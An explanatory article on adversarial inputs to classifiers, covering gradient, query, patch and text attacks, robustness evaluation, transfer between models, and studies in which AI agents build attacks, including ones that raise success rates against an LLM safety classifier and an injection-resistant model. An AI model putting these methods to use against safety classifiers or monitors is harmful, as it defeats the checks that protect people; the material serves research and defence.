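# Adversarial inputs that make deployed classifiers err, and how to find the affected instances

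## What is an adversarial input?

An adversarial input is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a mail filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and a camera in a car sorts traffic signs by type. The alteration, called a perturbation, is often so slight that a person sees no difference. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that looks unchanged to a person but that the network labels as something else. One trained model can run in thousands of places, so an input that makes one copy err may make many others err too.

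### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

A classifier computes a number, the score, and derives a label from it. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, by Lowd and Meek, studies mail filters that do this in a simple way. Training gives each word a weight, positive if the word occurs mostly in spam and negative if it occurs mostly in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and labels the message spam if the sum exceeds a fixed value, the decision threshold. Choosing the threshold means trading one kind of error against the other, since a lower threshold stops more spam but also more legitimate mail.

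When there are more than two labels, a network usually computes a score for each and picks the label with the highest score. A classifier for handwritten digits, for example, computes ten scores. The network commonly scales the scores to add up to 1, and people then read them as confidences.

Every possible input can be treated as a point in a space. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, consists of 784 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions with one label each, and the surface where two regions meet is the decision boundary. If a classifier chooses between two labels by comparing a score g(x) with a threshold of zero, the boundary is the set of inputs for which g(x) = 0. An attacker starts from an input on one side and looks for a nearby point on the other. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio,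 Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) points out that an input only just across the boundary is of limited use, because the defender can undo the attack by adjusting the threshold slightly. The attacker does better to keep going until the classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence.

An adversarial input, usually called an adversarial example in the literature, is an input altered under stated constraints to deceive a model at test time. This definition comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a survey by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues that covers twenty years of work. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) writes the altered input as x′ = x + δ, such that C(x′) ≠ C(x), where x is the original input, δ the perturbation and C(x) the label. This condition alone is too loose, because painting a "1" over a "7" also changes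 the label. The original label must also have been right, and the altered input must still be the same thing to a person. Researchers usually replace that last requirement with a limit they can measure, which is why the definition mentions stated constraints.

A small experiment by Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, shows how much the limit matters. They trained a compact network on handwritten digits, and it labelled 98.63% of the unaltered test images correctly. They let each pixel change by at most ε, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At ε = 0.15, the network labelled an altered "7" as a "1" with 70.69% confidence, though it had recognised the original with 99.86% confidence. The stronger of their two attacks reduced accuracy over the whole test set as follows.

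| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Share of digits labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% |
| 0.02 | 97.58% |
| 0.10 | 75.14% |
| 0.15 | 32.47% |
| 0.30 | 0.41% |

Another common measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly labelled inputs that the classifier mislabels after they are altered. Here it is roughly 67% at ε = 0.15. Either figure means little without its ε. At the largest ε values in the table, a person can see the change as a grey haze over the picture, but the digit is usually still legible.

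The direction of the change matters far more than its size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared adversarial digits with digits under random noise. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero on the model they were made for. Random noise about sixteen times as strong left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% right. A supplier who tests a product on noisy images therefore learns little about how it behaves under attack.

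Much the same is true of text classifiers. Hummel and colleagues applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages: digits in place of letters, extra spaces, and a polite closing line. The spam classifier they tested didn't pass any of the messages as legitimate, but this result covers only edits that weren't chosen to fool that particular classifier. Lowd and Meek found that adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, whereas adding well-chosen words got half of the blocked messages through.

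An adversarial version of a spam message must still advertise its product, and an adversarial version of a malicious file must still do its damage, but neither has to look the same to a person as the original. Biggio and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious PDF files under this constraint. Because removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, they only added a few keywords.

### Evasion, poisoning and ordinary error

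*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It sorts attacks first by whether they happen in training, when a model learns from data, or in deployment, when it labels new inputs. Poisoning attacks happen in training, and the attacker controls part of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. In evasion attacks, which happen in deployment, the attacker changes only the input, and the
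changed input is called an adversarial input.

The difference between poisoning and evasion matters when investigating a failure. A poisoned model results from an event that an investigator can look for, such as tampering with a dataset. A model can be open to evasion even if its data was clean, its code was correct, and the people who trained it made no mistakes. A backdoor is a mixed case, in which the attacker plants a pattern during training and later adds the same pattern to inputs to trigger the error. Vassilev and colleagues class it as poisoning.

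Classifiers also err without an attacker. The digit network above mislabelled 1.37% of the ordinary test images. The NIST taxonomy excludes plain inaccuracy, and Tekeste and colleagues exclude errors that arise when data change naturally, for instance when a camera records weather that was rare in its training images. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), a paper on spam, gives the reason for separating the two kinds of error. Data change over time in many fields, but under attack they change in response to the classifier. When engineers improve a spam filter, spammers rewrite their mail to evade it, so accuracy on past data is a poor guide to accuracy on future data. A team handling an incident cannot tell from a mislabelled file alone which kind of error occurred, so it has to establish whether somebody altered the file.

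### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and can inspect its weights. Vassilev and colleagues also include knowledge of the training data and the architecture. They call this a very strong assumption and say the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case. But the assumption is hardly strong when the developer has published the weights, since anyone can download them.

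An attacker with query access can only send inputs and see outputs (a black-box attack). Some services return only the final label, while others return scores, which show the attacker whether a small change has moved the input towards the boundary. In *Good Word Attacks*, an attacker with no feedback had to add up to 150 words to get half of the blocked spam through, but 30 words were enough for an attacker who could send test messages to the filter. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) compared eleven attacks on eight models that read ballots, and an attack that uses scores did the most damage on five of the eight. Hiding the scores therefore makes an attack harder, but not impossible.

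Many cases fall between these two. An attacker may know what type of classifier is in use without having its weights, and can then train a substitute. The attacker makes adversarial inputs on the substitute, called the source model, and uses them against the classifier under attack, called the target model. Inputs that also work on the target are said to transfer. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files, labelled by the target, and evaded the target almost as often as with full knowledge of it. Attackers are rarely completely ignorant of the target. Biggio and Roli observe in their 2018 survey, *Wild Patterns*, that even an attacker who can only query a system knows what it is for, and so has a fair idea of the kind of data it was trained on and which changes are worth trying.

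Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the classifier must give a particular wrong label that the attacker has chosen. At a door with face recognition, a person on a watch list only needs to avoid a match with their own record, so an untargeted attack is enough. An intruder who wants to enter as a particular employee needs a targeted attack. Untargeted attacks are usually easier because they only need to lower the score of the correct label. When there are only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same. Older security literature also uses "targeted" for an attack on a specific set of inputs or a specific user, whatever the wrong label, and Biggio and Roli keep this usage.

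### From spam filters to image networks

The first adversarial inputs to be studied systematically were e-mails. By 2004 spammers were adding harmless words to their messages and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Dalvi and colleagues described this as a game in which both sides incur penalties for their actions. The spammer incurs one for every change and will stop once the message no longer sells anything. They assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely, which they admitted was unlikely in practice.

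The filters of that time were simple, but in 2013 two groups independently showed that more complex models could be fooled too. Both groups followed the gradient, which means they calculated the direction in which a change to the input shifts the classifier's output fastest. Biggio and colleagues got a "3" classified as a "7", and got malicious PDFs past a linear classifier almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords. Szegedy's group altered photographs of different things until AlexNet, a leading deep network for images at the time, labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where the full range of a pixel is 1.

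The ostrich examples made the subject famous, and many later papers date the field from 2014. The 2018 and 2026 surveys both call this a misconception. The error matters because it suggests that only deep networks have this weakness. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) already noted that linear classifiers have it too. An organisation that checks only its neural networks may therefore miss other affected systems.

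### One model, many installations

Szegedy and colleagues also tested their adversarial digits on separately trained models other than the ones they had made them for, and the error rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models. Most organisations also face a simpler case, in which the same model runs in several places. A model object is a specific trained model, stored as a file of weights with a version, and a deployed instance is one running installation of it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) takes the term "instance" from software security, where it means a specific computer or service that uses a vulnerable product.

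Suppose a company trains a classifier to decide whether a picture shows a person, and puts the same weights file into a phone app, a door camera and a server that checks uploaded photographs. The company then has one model object and three deployed instances. The phone compresses each photograph before classifying it, the camera shrinks a video frame, and the server classifies the file unchanged. The app reports a person at a score of 0.5 or higher, while the camera requires 0.8. If someone alters a picture of a person so that its score drops from 0.95 to 0.6, the camera misses the person but the app still reports one. Compression on the phone may also remove part of the perturbation, in which case the score drops less there.

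The phone that takes a picture can affect whether a classifier labels it correctly. For *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues photographed the same on-screen pictures with five phones and ran one network with fixed weights on the photographs. For 14 to 17% of the images, the network was right on one phone's photograph and wrong on another's. Overall accuracy was similar on all five phones, so an average would have hidden the disagreement. Compression and image processing explained much of it, and Cidon and colleagues found no evidence that processors or operating systems contributed significantly.

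No attacker was involved in that case, but the digit experiment showed a similar effect on deliberately altered images. When Hummel and colleagues rounded the images altered at ε = 0.15 to 16 shades of grey before classifying them, accuracy rose from 32.47% to 46.56% with the same weights. An installation that happened to include this step would have correctly classified some of the inputs that fooled an otherwise identical one. It would still have misclassified more than half of the altered images, and an attacker who knew about the rounding could have allowed for it.

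Sharing a weights file with a fooled instance is a strong reason to suspect another instance, but it doesn't prove that a given input will work on it. An instance with a different file may also be vulnerable, because adversarial inputs can transfer between models. Once an attacker has fooled one instance, the defender has to find out which others the same input would fool, and which a new input would fool.

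## How are inputs crafted to make a classifier err?

To craft an adversarial input, an attacker needs to know how small changes to each part of the input affect the classifier's score. An attacker with full access to the classifier can calculate these effects, and one with query access can estimate them. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features as early spam filters did, is the simplest example of why small changes are enough.

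### A linear example

Suppose a classifier has 10,000 features, such as the pixels of a 100-by-100 greyscale image. Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the decision threshold is zero. One input scores 0.8, so the classifier labels it positive. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about two and a half of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file.

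The attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but 10,000 of them together lower it by 1.0, from 0.8 to −0.2, which flips the label.

If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, about half of the changes would raise the score and half would lower it, so they would nearly cancel out. The typical net shift would be 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. Flipping the label would require a shift 80 times that size, which in practice never happens.

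*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows that an attacker who can change each of n features by up to ε can shift the score by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of the weights. This shift grows in proportion to the number of features, whereas the shift from random noise grows only with its square root. An attacker can therefore shift the score further on inputs with many features, such as photographs.

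For a linear classifier, a defender can also calculate exactly how much each pixel can change before the score could reach the threshold. This limit is the score's distance from the threshold divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.8 / 100 = 0.008 per pixel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested a trained linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of the ordinary digits wrong, but 99% after each pixel was shifted by 0.25 in the direction that moved the score toward the wrong digit.

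### Following the gradient

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Near any given input, however, the network behaves roughly like a linear classifier, and the gradient takes the place of the weights. Developers train a network by calculating how a quantity called the loss, which is high when the output is wrong, changes with each weight. They then adjust the weights to lower it. An attacker runs the same calculation with the weights held fixed, finds how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign step does this once:

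x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label, and ∇ₓL the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves by the full ε up or down. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired wrong label and moves the input against its gradient.

This step is optimal for a linear classifier with two labels. For a network it is an approximation, because the gradient changes with the input, but it still works well. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, one step with ε = 0.25 made a network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels.

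Projected gradient descent replaces the single large step with many small ones and recalculates the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where xᵗ is the input after t steps and α is the size of a step. The symbol Π stands for projection, which means moving the result back to the nearest allowed input whenever a step leaves the permitted range. Suppose that ε is 0.03, α is 0.01 and a pixel starts at 0.50. Three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, so the projection puts it back at 0.53, while other pixels can still move.

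The search may end at a poor solution, so attackers usually repeat it from several random starting points within the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues ran the search 100,000 times for each of a handful of images. The end points lay far apart, but the loss at each was nearly the same. They concluded that an attack that uses only gradients will do little better than projected gradient descent. Later work showed that this holds only if the settings of projected gradient descent suit the network under test.

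### Looking for the smallest change

The methods above fix the size of the perturbation and raise the loss as far as they can. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

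The first term is the size of the perturbation. The second, f, is a margin calculated from the logits Z, which are the network's raw scores before it scales them to add up to 1. If the logit for "cat" is 9 and the logit for "dog" is 6, and the attacker wants "dog", then f is 3. It falls to zero when the two logits are equal. With κ = 0, raising "dog" above "cat" lowers f no further. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until "dog" leads by 5, which makes the wrong label harder to undo. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker looks for the smallest value that still produces the wrong label.

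The size of a perturbation depends on how one measures it. Carlini and Wagner built a separate attack for each of three common measures:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, the limit used in the examples so far.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, so many small changes can still add up to a short distance.
- L0 is the number of changed pixels, however large each change is.

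None of the three measures matches human perception perfectly, so a supplier who claims that a classifier withstands attack has to state both the measure and the limit used.

An image file stores pixel values as whole numbers, so the attacker also has to round the result. In one case, Carlini and Wagner fooled a photograph classifier by changing only the last bit of each pixel. Rounding can spoil an attack that relies on such small changes, but they were able to repair the damage every time by adjusting one pixel at a time.

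Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions for crafting adversarial inputs and found that the best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three. Cross-entropy, the loss that most developers train with, did worst. When a network is almost certain of a label, its scaled score stays close to 1 as the pixels change, so the gradient is nearly zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change them, even though the logits (the scores before scaling) still change steadily.

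Some defences look stronger than they are because the attacks used to test them fail to find adversarial inputs that still exist, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Defensive distillation, a training method then considered promising, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image.

A deployed instance can mask its gradients without anyone intending it, for example by rounding a picture to 16 shades of grey, as Hummel and colleagues did with their altered digits. A slight change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the calculated gradient is zero. An attacker who knows about the rounding can apply it when computing the label and ignore it when computing the gradient. If a standard attack fails on an instance with such a step, the evaluator should repeat the attack with this correction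 before calling the instance robust.

### Attacking with queries alone

An attacker who cannot see the weights can still measure the response of the score. The direct way is to change one pixel slightly, first up and then down, and compare the results:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ stands for a change to pixel i alone, and h is the size of the change. The attacker calculates the loss from the scores that the service returns. This takes two queries per pixel value, so one gradient takes 1,568 queries for a digit of 28 by 28 pixels and more than 300,000 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has three values per pixel.

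Attackers save queries by changing all pixels at once in a random pattern, measuring how the loss changes, and averaging over many patterns. This gives a rough estimate of the gradient, which is often enough. In the linear example, an attacker who gets the direction right for only 95% of the pixels still lowers the score by 0.9 and flips the label.

Other methods don't use a gradient. Square Attack changes square blocks of the image at random and keeps a change if it brings the image closer to a wrong label. If the service returns only labels, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it step by step towards the original, stepping back whenever the classifier gives the correct label.

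Rounding the published scores slows attacks that rely on them. If the classifier in the linear example reported its score to two decimals, moving one pixel by 0.01 would produce no visible change in the score. The attacker would have to use larger changes or move many pixels together. Query attacks also leave a trace in the service's log, where thousands of nearly identical inputs are a reason to investigate. An attacker with a copy of the weights can do the same work on a private computer, so the defender sees only the finished input.

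### What an evaluation uses in 2026

AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers, combines several of these methods. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* after finding that many evaluators ran projected gradient descent with unsuitable settings. A fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss both caused attacks to fail. In one defended network, the gradients of the cross-entropy loss were almost all zero. Dividing the network's logits by a constant, which doesn't change its labels, was enough to make the attack much more successful.

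AutoAttack therefore adjusts the step size as it goes. The search begins with large steps and halves them when fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or when progress has stopped. It also adds an objective that does not depend on the scale of the logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The numerator is a margin like Carlini and Wagner's, with z_y as the logit of the correct label. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all logits by the same positive number doesn't change the ratio. A classifier with only two labels, such as a malware filter, has no third logit, so an evaluator has to replace this part of the test.

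| Method | What it needs | Use in current evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign step | Gradients, one step | Quick check that the gradients are usable |
| Projected gradient descent | Gradients, many steps | Two of AutoAttack's four parts, with automatic step size |
| Carlini-Wagner margin | Gradients and logits | In rescaled form, the objective of one of those two parts |
| Search for the nearest boundary | Gradients | A third part, called FAB |
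| Search by queries | Scores only | The fourth part, Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per input |

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a "minimal test", and its results should still be read that way, because a better attack may lower accuracy further. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, therefore lists accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy found with any known attack.

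AutoAttack is still the standard for comparison in 2026. For example, *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) proposes a faster way to screen models and judges it by how closely its ranking agrees with AutoAttack's. Talluri also cites an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. That attack corrects for cases in which one term of the objective dominates the gradient and misdirects the search.

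More seriously, each run tests only one measure of a change's size, at one limit. When Talluri tested leading defended models against several kinds of change, accuracy under the worst kind was 23.5 percentage points below the average. That result comes from a single researcher's framework, but it agrees with a 2023 benchmark cited in the same paper, in which 16 models did worse than random guessing once the attacker could choose among nine attacks. An organisation whose supplier reports one robustness figure should ask which kinds of change the figure covers.

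### One perturbation for many inputs

All the methods so far compute a new perturbation for each input. This isn't necessary in the linear example, because the best perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights. The same pattern lowers every input's score by 1.0, so it flips the label of every input that scores between 0 and 1.0, including inputs the attacker has never seen.

A network's gradient differs from one input to the next, but the gradients often have enough in common for a shared perturbation to work. To find one, the attacker collects a sample of inputs and looks for the single δ, within the permitted size, that gives the highest average loss:

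maximise the average of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) over the sample, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that can make a classifier err on many different inputs. It usually has to be larger than a perturbation made for one input, and it fails on some inputs. Finding it takes skill and access, but once it is found, anyone can add it to any picture, even in a live video stream where there is no time to compute a new one. A perturbation recovered from one incident may therefore work on quite different pictures, and it is worth testing on them when defending a classifier.

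### Patches and printed patterns

An attacker who wants to fool a camera can rarely change every pixel, but may be able to put a sticker on an object. A patch is a small region that the attacker controls completely. Written as a formula, the altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where p is the pattern and the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it. The attacker follows the gradient as before but updates only p. The limit here is the area, and the colours inside it can change as much as the attacker likes. A person will notice the patch but may take it for decoration. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* points out that the same situation arises on a screen. An AI agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots may see a banner advertisement, and whoever bought the advertisement controls that part of the picture.

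A pattern computed for one exact picture often fails when the camera moves. In the linear example, if the signs of the weights follow no regular order, sliding the perturbation sideways by one pixel puts about half of the changes in the wrong direction, so the shift in the score drops from 1.0 to about 0.01. Real networks are less sensitive because neighbouring pixels tend to affect the score in similar ways. Even so, NVIDIA found that patches made without allowing for movement needed pixel-perfect placement and were unlikely to work as stickers.

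The remedy is to average over transformations, a method known as expectation over transformation. At each step the attacker applies random changes of angle, size, position and brightness to the picture, computes the gradient for each version, and moves in the average direction:

maximise the average of L(θ, T(x′), y) over random transformations T

The resulting pattern is less effective than one tuned to a single view, but it works over a range of views. Attackers who intend to print it also use only colours that a printer can reproduce. Testing a camera system with one flat, evenly lit image of a patch gives little evidence of whether the patch would work in the street.

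The same averaging can account for differences between instances. If one instance compresses its images and another shrinks them, the attacker can include both operations among the transformations and search for one input that makes both err.

### Programs, documents and text

Pictures are easy to alter because any small change to the pixels gives another valid picture. But a program will probably stop running if an attacker changes arbitrary bytes, so attackers limit themselves to changes that preserve the program's function, such as adding content it never uses.

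Suppose the attacker in the linear example could only raise features, not lower them. The attacker could then lower the score only by raising the 5,000 features with negative weights. Raising each of them by 0.01 would lower the score by 0.5, to 0.3, which would not change the label. To reach the threshold, the attacker would have to raise each by 0.016, twice as much as without the restriction. The restriction makes the attack harder, but a malicious file need not resemble the original, so the attacker can add a lot of content.

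In their attack on the PDF detector, Biggio and colleagues expressed the add-only rule by requiring that no feature fall below its original value. Many features are counts, such as how often a keyword occurs, and can only change by whole numbers. They therefore chose the possible change that best aligned with the gradient. One addition can also change several features at once, so the attacker has to check that a real file with the desired features exists.

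A further difficulty is that a search may arrive at a file unlike anything in the training data. The score there is hardly more than a guess, and if the attacker is working with a substitute, the real classifier may well disagree. To avoid this, Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate files:

minimise ĝ(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here ĝ is the substitute's score, where a lower value means "legitimate". The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ, k measures how close x is to each within a range set by h, and λ sets the weight of this closeness. With a larger λ the attacker has to make more changes, but the search is less likely to get stuck before it finds a file that the substitute classifies as legitimate. The altered files also resemble ordinary files more closely in the features the classifier uses, so a filter that rejects unusual files may not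 stop them.

Text combines both problems, since words are discrete and the message must keep its meaning. A network represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. A small step along the gradient leads to a point between words that no one can type. Attackers instead use the gradient to rank possible replacements:

estimated change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

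where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the present word and its replacement, and ∇L is the gradient at that position. The attacker tries the best few candidates on the classifier, keeps the one that works best, and goes on to the next word. The estimate is often poor because replacing a word is a large jump, which is why the trial matters.

Text has no agreed equivalent of ε. Changing one word in a hundred is a small edit by count, but if the word is "not", the meaning is reversed. Evaluators may limit the number of edits, allow only synonyms or paraphrases, or ask people whether the meaning has survived. Attack success rates are comparable only if the evaluators used the same rules.

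### When a vision-language model does the classifying

Some systems now classify images with a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in words. The model converts the image into tokens, the units in which it processes text, and joins them to the question's tokens. It then computes a logit, or score, for every token that could come next. If the system always picks the token with the highest logit, the model works as a classifier whose possible labels are all the tokens in its vocabulary.

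The older methods work almost unchanged on models that take both an image and text. NVIDIA gave such a model a picture of a red traffic light with the fixed question "should I stop or go?". The attacker had full access to the model but could change only the image. Projected gradient descent on the difference between the "stop" and "go" logits raised "go" above "stop" within eight steps.

However, the model can make a much wider range of errors than an ordinary traffic-light classifier, which can only choose from its fixed labels. NVIDIA also got the model to answer "eject", which no designer would have planned for. Software that uses the answer should therefore accept only the expected words and treat everything else as a fault. This check would catch "eject" but not a wrong "go".

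### AI agents that build attacks

Breaking a defence used to take an expert who could read its code, find out why standard attacks failed and adapt them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this work AI agents can do. It includes 51 implementations of published defences for image classifiers and 24 simplified versions from a course for students. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within a fixed limit. The attack succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on them falls below half of its original value.

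The table combines their results of March 2025 with those in the conference version of that July, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

| Agent based on | Student exercises broken | Published code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The gap between the columns came largely from untidy research code. The agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted 31 of the 51 published defences into a form it could attack and obtained usable gradients for 22. It completed a single gradient step on 13 and a full attack on 11. No agent in the March tests broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of one software library. A human expert could have dealt with many of these obstacles.

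These figures describe models from 2024 and 2025 and are best read as a lower limit for current ones. However, Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so a success in the benchmark doesn't prove that the defence would fail with the best settings. Attempts already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

Later studies have moved to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence, using both human attackers and automated methods. The attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

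In *Claudini* (2026), agents with full access to the models under attack improved the attack algorithms. One target was an open-weight classifier that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, the best earlier algorithm succeeded 48% of the time, while the agents' best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. On a language model trained to resist instructions hidden in its input, the success rate rose from 82% to 100%, even though the agents had developed the algorithm on other models.

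Most of the gain came from recombining known attacks and adjusting their settings; new ideas were rare. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks. But that library is public, so a classifier that withstood every known attack last year may fail this year even if nobody has changed it. Robustness results should therefore include the test date and a list of the attacks used.

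## Why do separately trained classifiers share the same weakness?

An input made to fool one classifier may also fool another that has a different design, weights and training data. This is surprising because networks usually start training from random weights and end with different ones, so we might expect each to have its own flaws. Researchers have offered several explanations, all of which have to account for how far the gradients of separately trained models point in the same direction. An evaluator can measure this alignment.

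### How much of an attack carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what happens to the target model when an attacker follows the gradient of the source model. If the perturbation has L2 size ε, the target's loss rises by about

Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, ‖∇ℓ‖ is its length, and θ is the angle between the gradients of the two models. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is negative, the attack makes the target more certain of the correct label. An attacker with full access to the target has a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the fraction of that attacker's effect that a transferred attack achieves.

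Suppose the cosine is 0.3, and an attack computed on the target would raise its loss by 2.0. The transferred attack then raises the loss by only 0.6. To raise it by 2.0, the attacker would need a perturbation about 3.3 times as large, which a person might notice.

Two linear classifiers, each with 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, have a cosine of 0.3 if their weights have the same sign for 65% of the pixels and opposite signs for the rest. A perturbation of 0.01 per pixel, designed to fool one of them (the source), lowers the source's score by 1.0 and the other's (the target's) by 0.3. This flips the target's label for an input with a target score of 0.2, but not for one with a score of 0.8. Flipping the second label would require changing each pixel by about 0.027. If the classifiers' weights were unrelated, their signs would match for about half of the pixels, and the cosine would typically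 be around 0.01, about a thirtieth as large.

The length of the target's gradient matters as much as the angle. At the same ε, the loss rises twice as much for a target with a cosine of 0.3 and a gradient of length 4 as for one with a cosine of 0.6 and a gradient of length 1. Demontis and colleagues found that regularisation, which penalises large weights during training and gives a smoother model, shortens the gradient and makes the target harder to fool. Comparing gradient lengths works only between models of the same type. Their logistic classifier had the longest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

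They tested the formula on handwritten 8s and 9s. The source and target models were trained on separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attacker sent no queries to the target. The attack kept more of its effect on the target when the two models' gradients had a higher cosine similarity. Smoother source models produced inputs that transferred better, even when trained on only a fifth of the digits. The loss of a less regularised model has many small bumps that depend on its training sample, and an attack may exploit a bump that the target's loss doesn't have.

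Some of the targets were random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient, but inputs made on other kinds of models still fooled them. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests did much better in a second test, on Android malware, because the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features to an app, and that few changes seldom affect all the trees. The malware test otherwise confirmed the results on digits.

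The formula treats the loss as linear around the input, so it is reliable only for small perturbations or smooth models. It also takes the cosine as given, so it doesn't explain why the cosine should be well above zero for separately trained models.

### Small effects in many dimensions

The oldest explanation, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is that classifiers behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes to an input add up. According to the same paper, adversarial inputs transfer between models because models that learn the same task end up with similar weights. For example, if a pixel is usually dark in a 3 and light in a 7, two linear classifiers trained to tell the digits apart will probably give it weights of the same sign.

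The linear account explains well why a single model is vulnerable, but it explains transfer less well. Two linear classifiers with unrelated weights would each be easy to fool, but not with the same input, so the number of dimensions cannot explain why they fail together. Similar weights must explain it, but the linear account gives little detail about which weights will be similar, or how similar. It therefore cannot predict the wide differences between pairs of models that Szegedy and colleagues found.

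*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) similarly objects that linearity allows an attacker to use gradients but does not determine which directions are sensitive.

### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute the shared weakness to patterns in the data. Photographs contain patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to a person, and a small perturbation can change them to indicate a different label. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a classifier uses these patterns along with the ones people recognise. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that changes those patterns can fool both.

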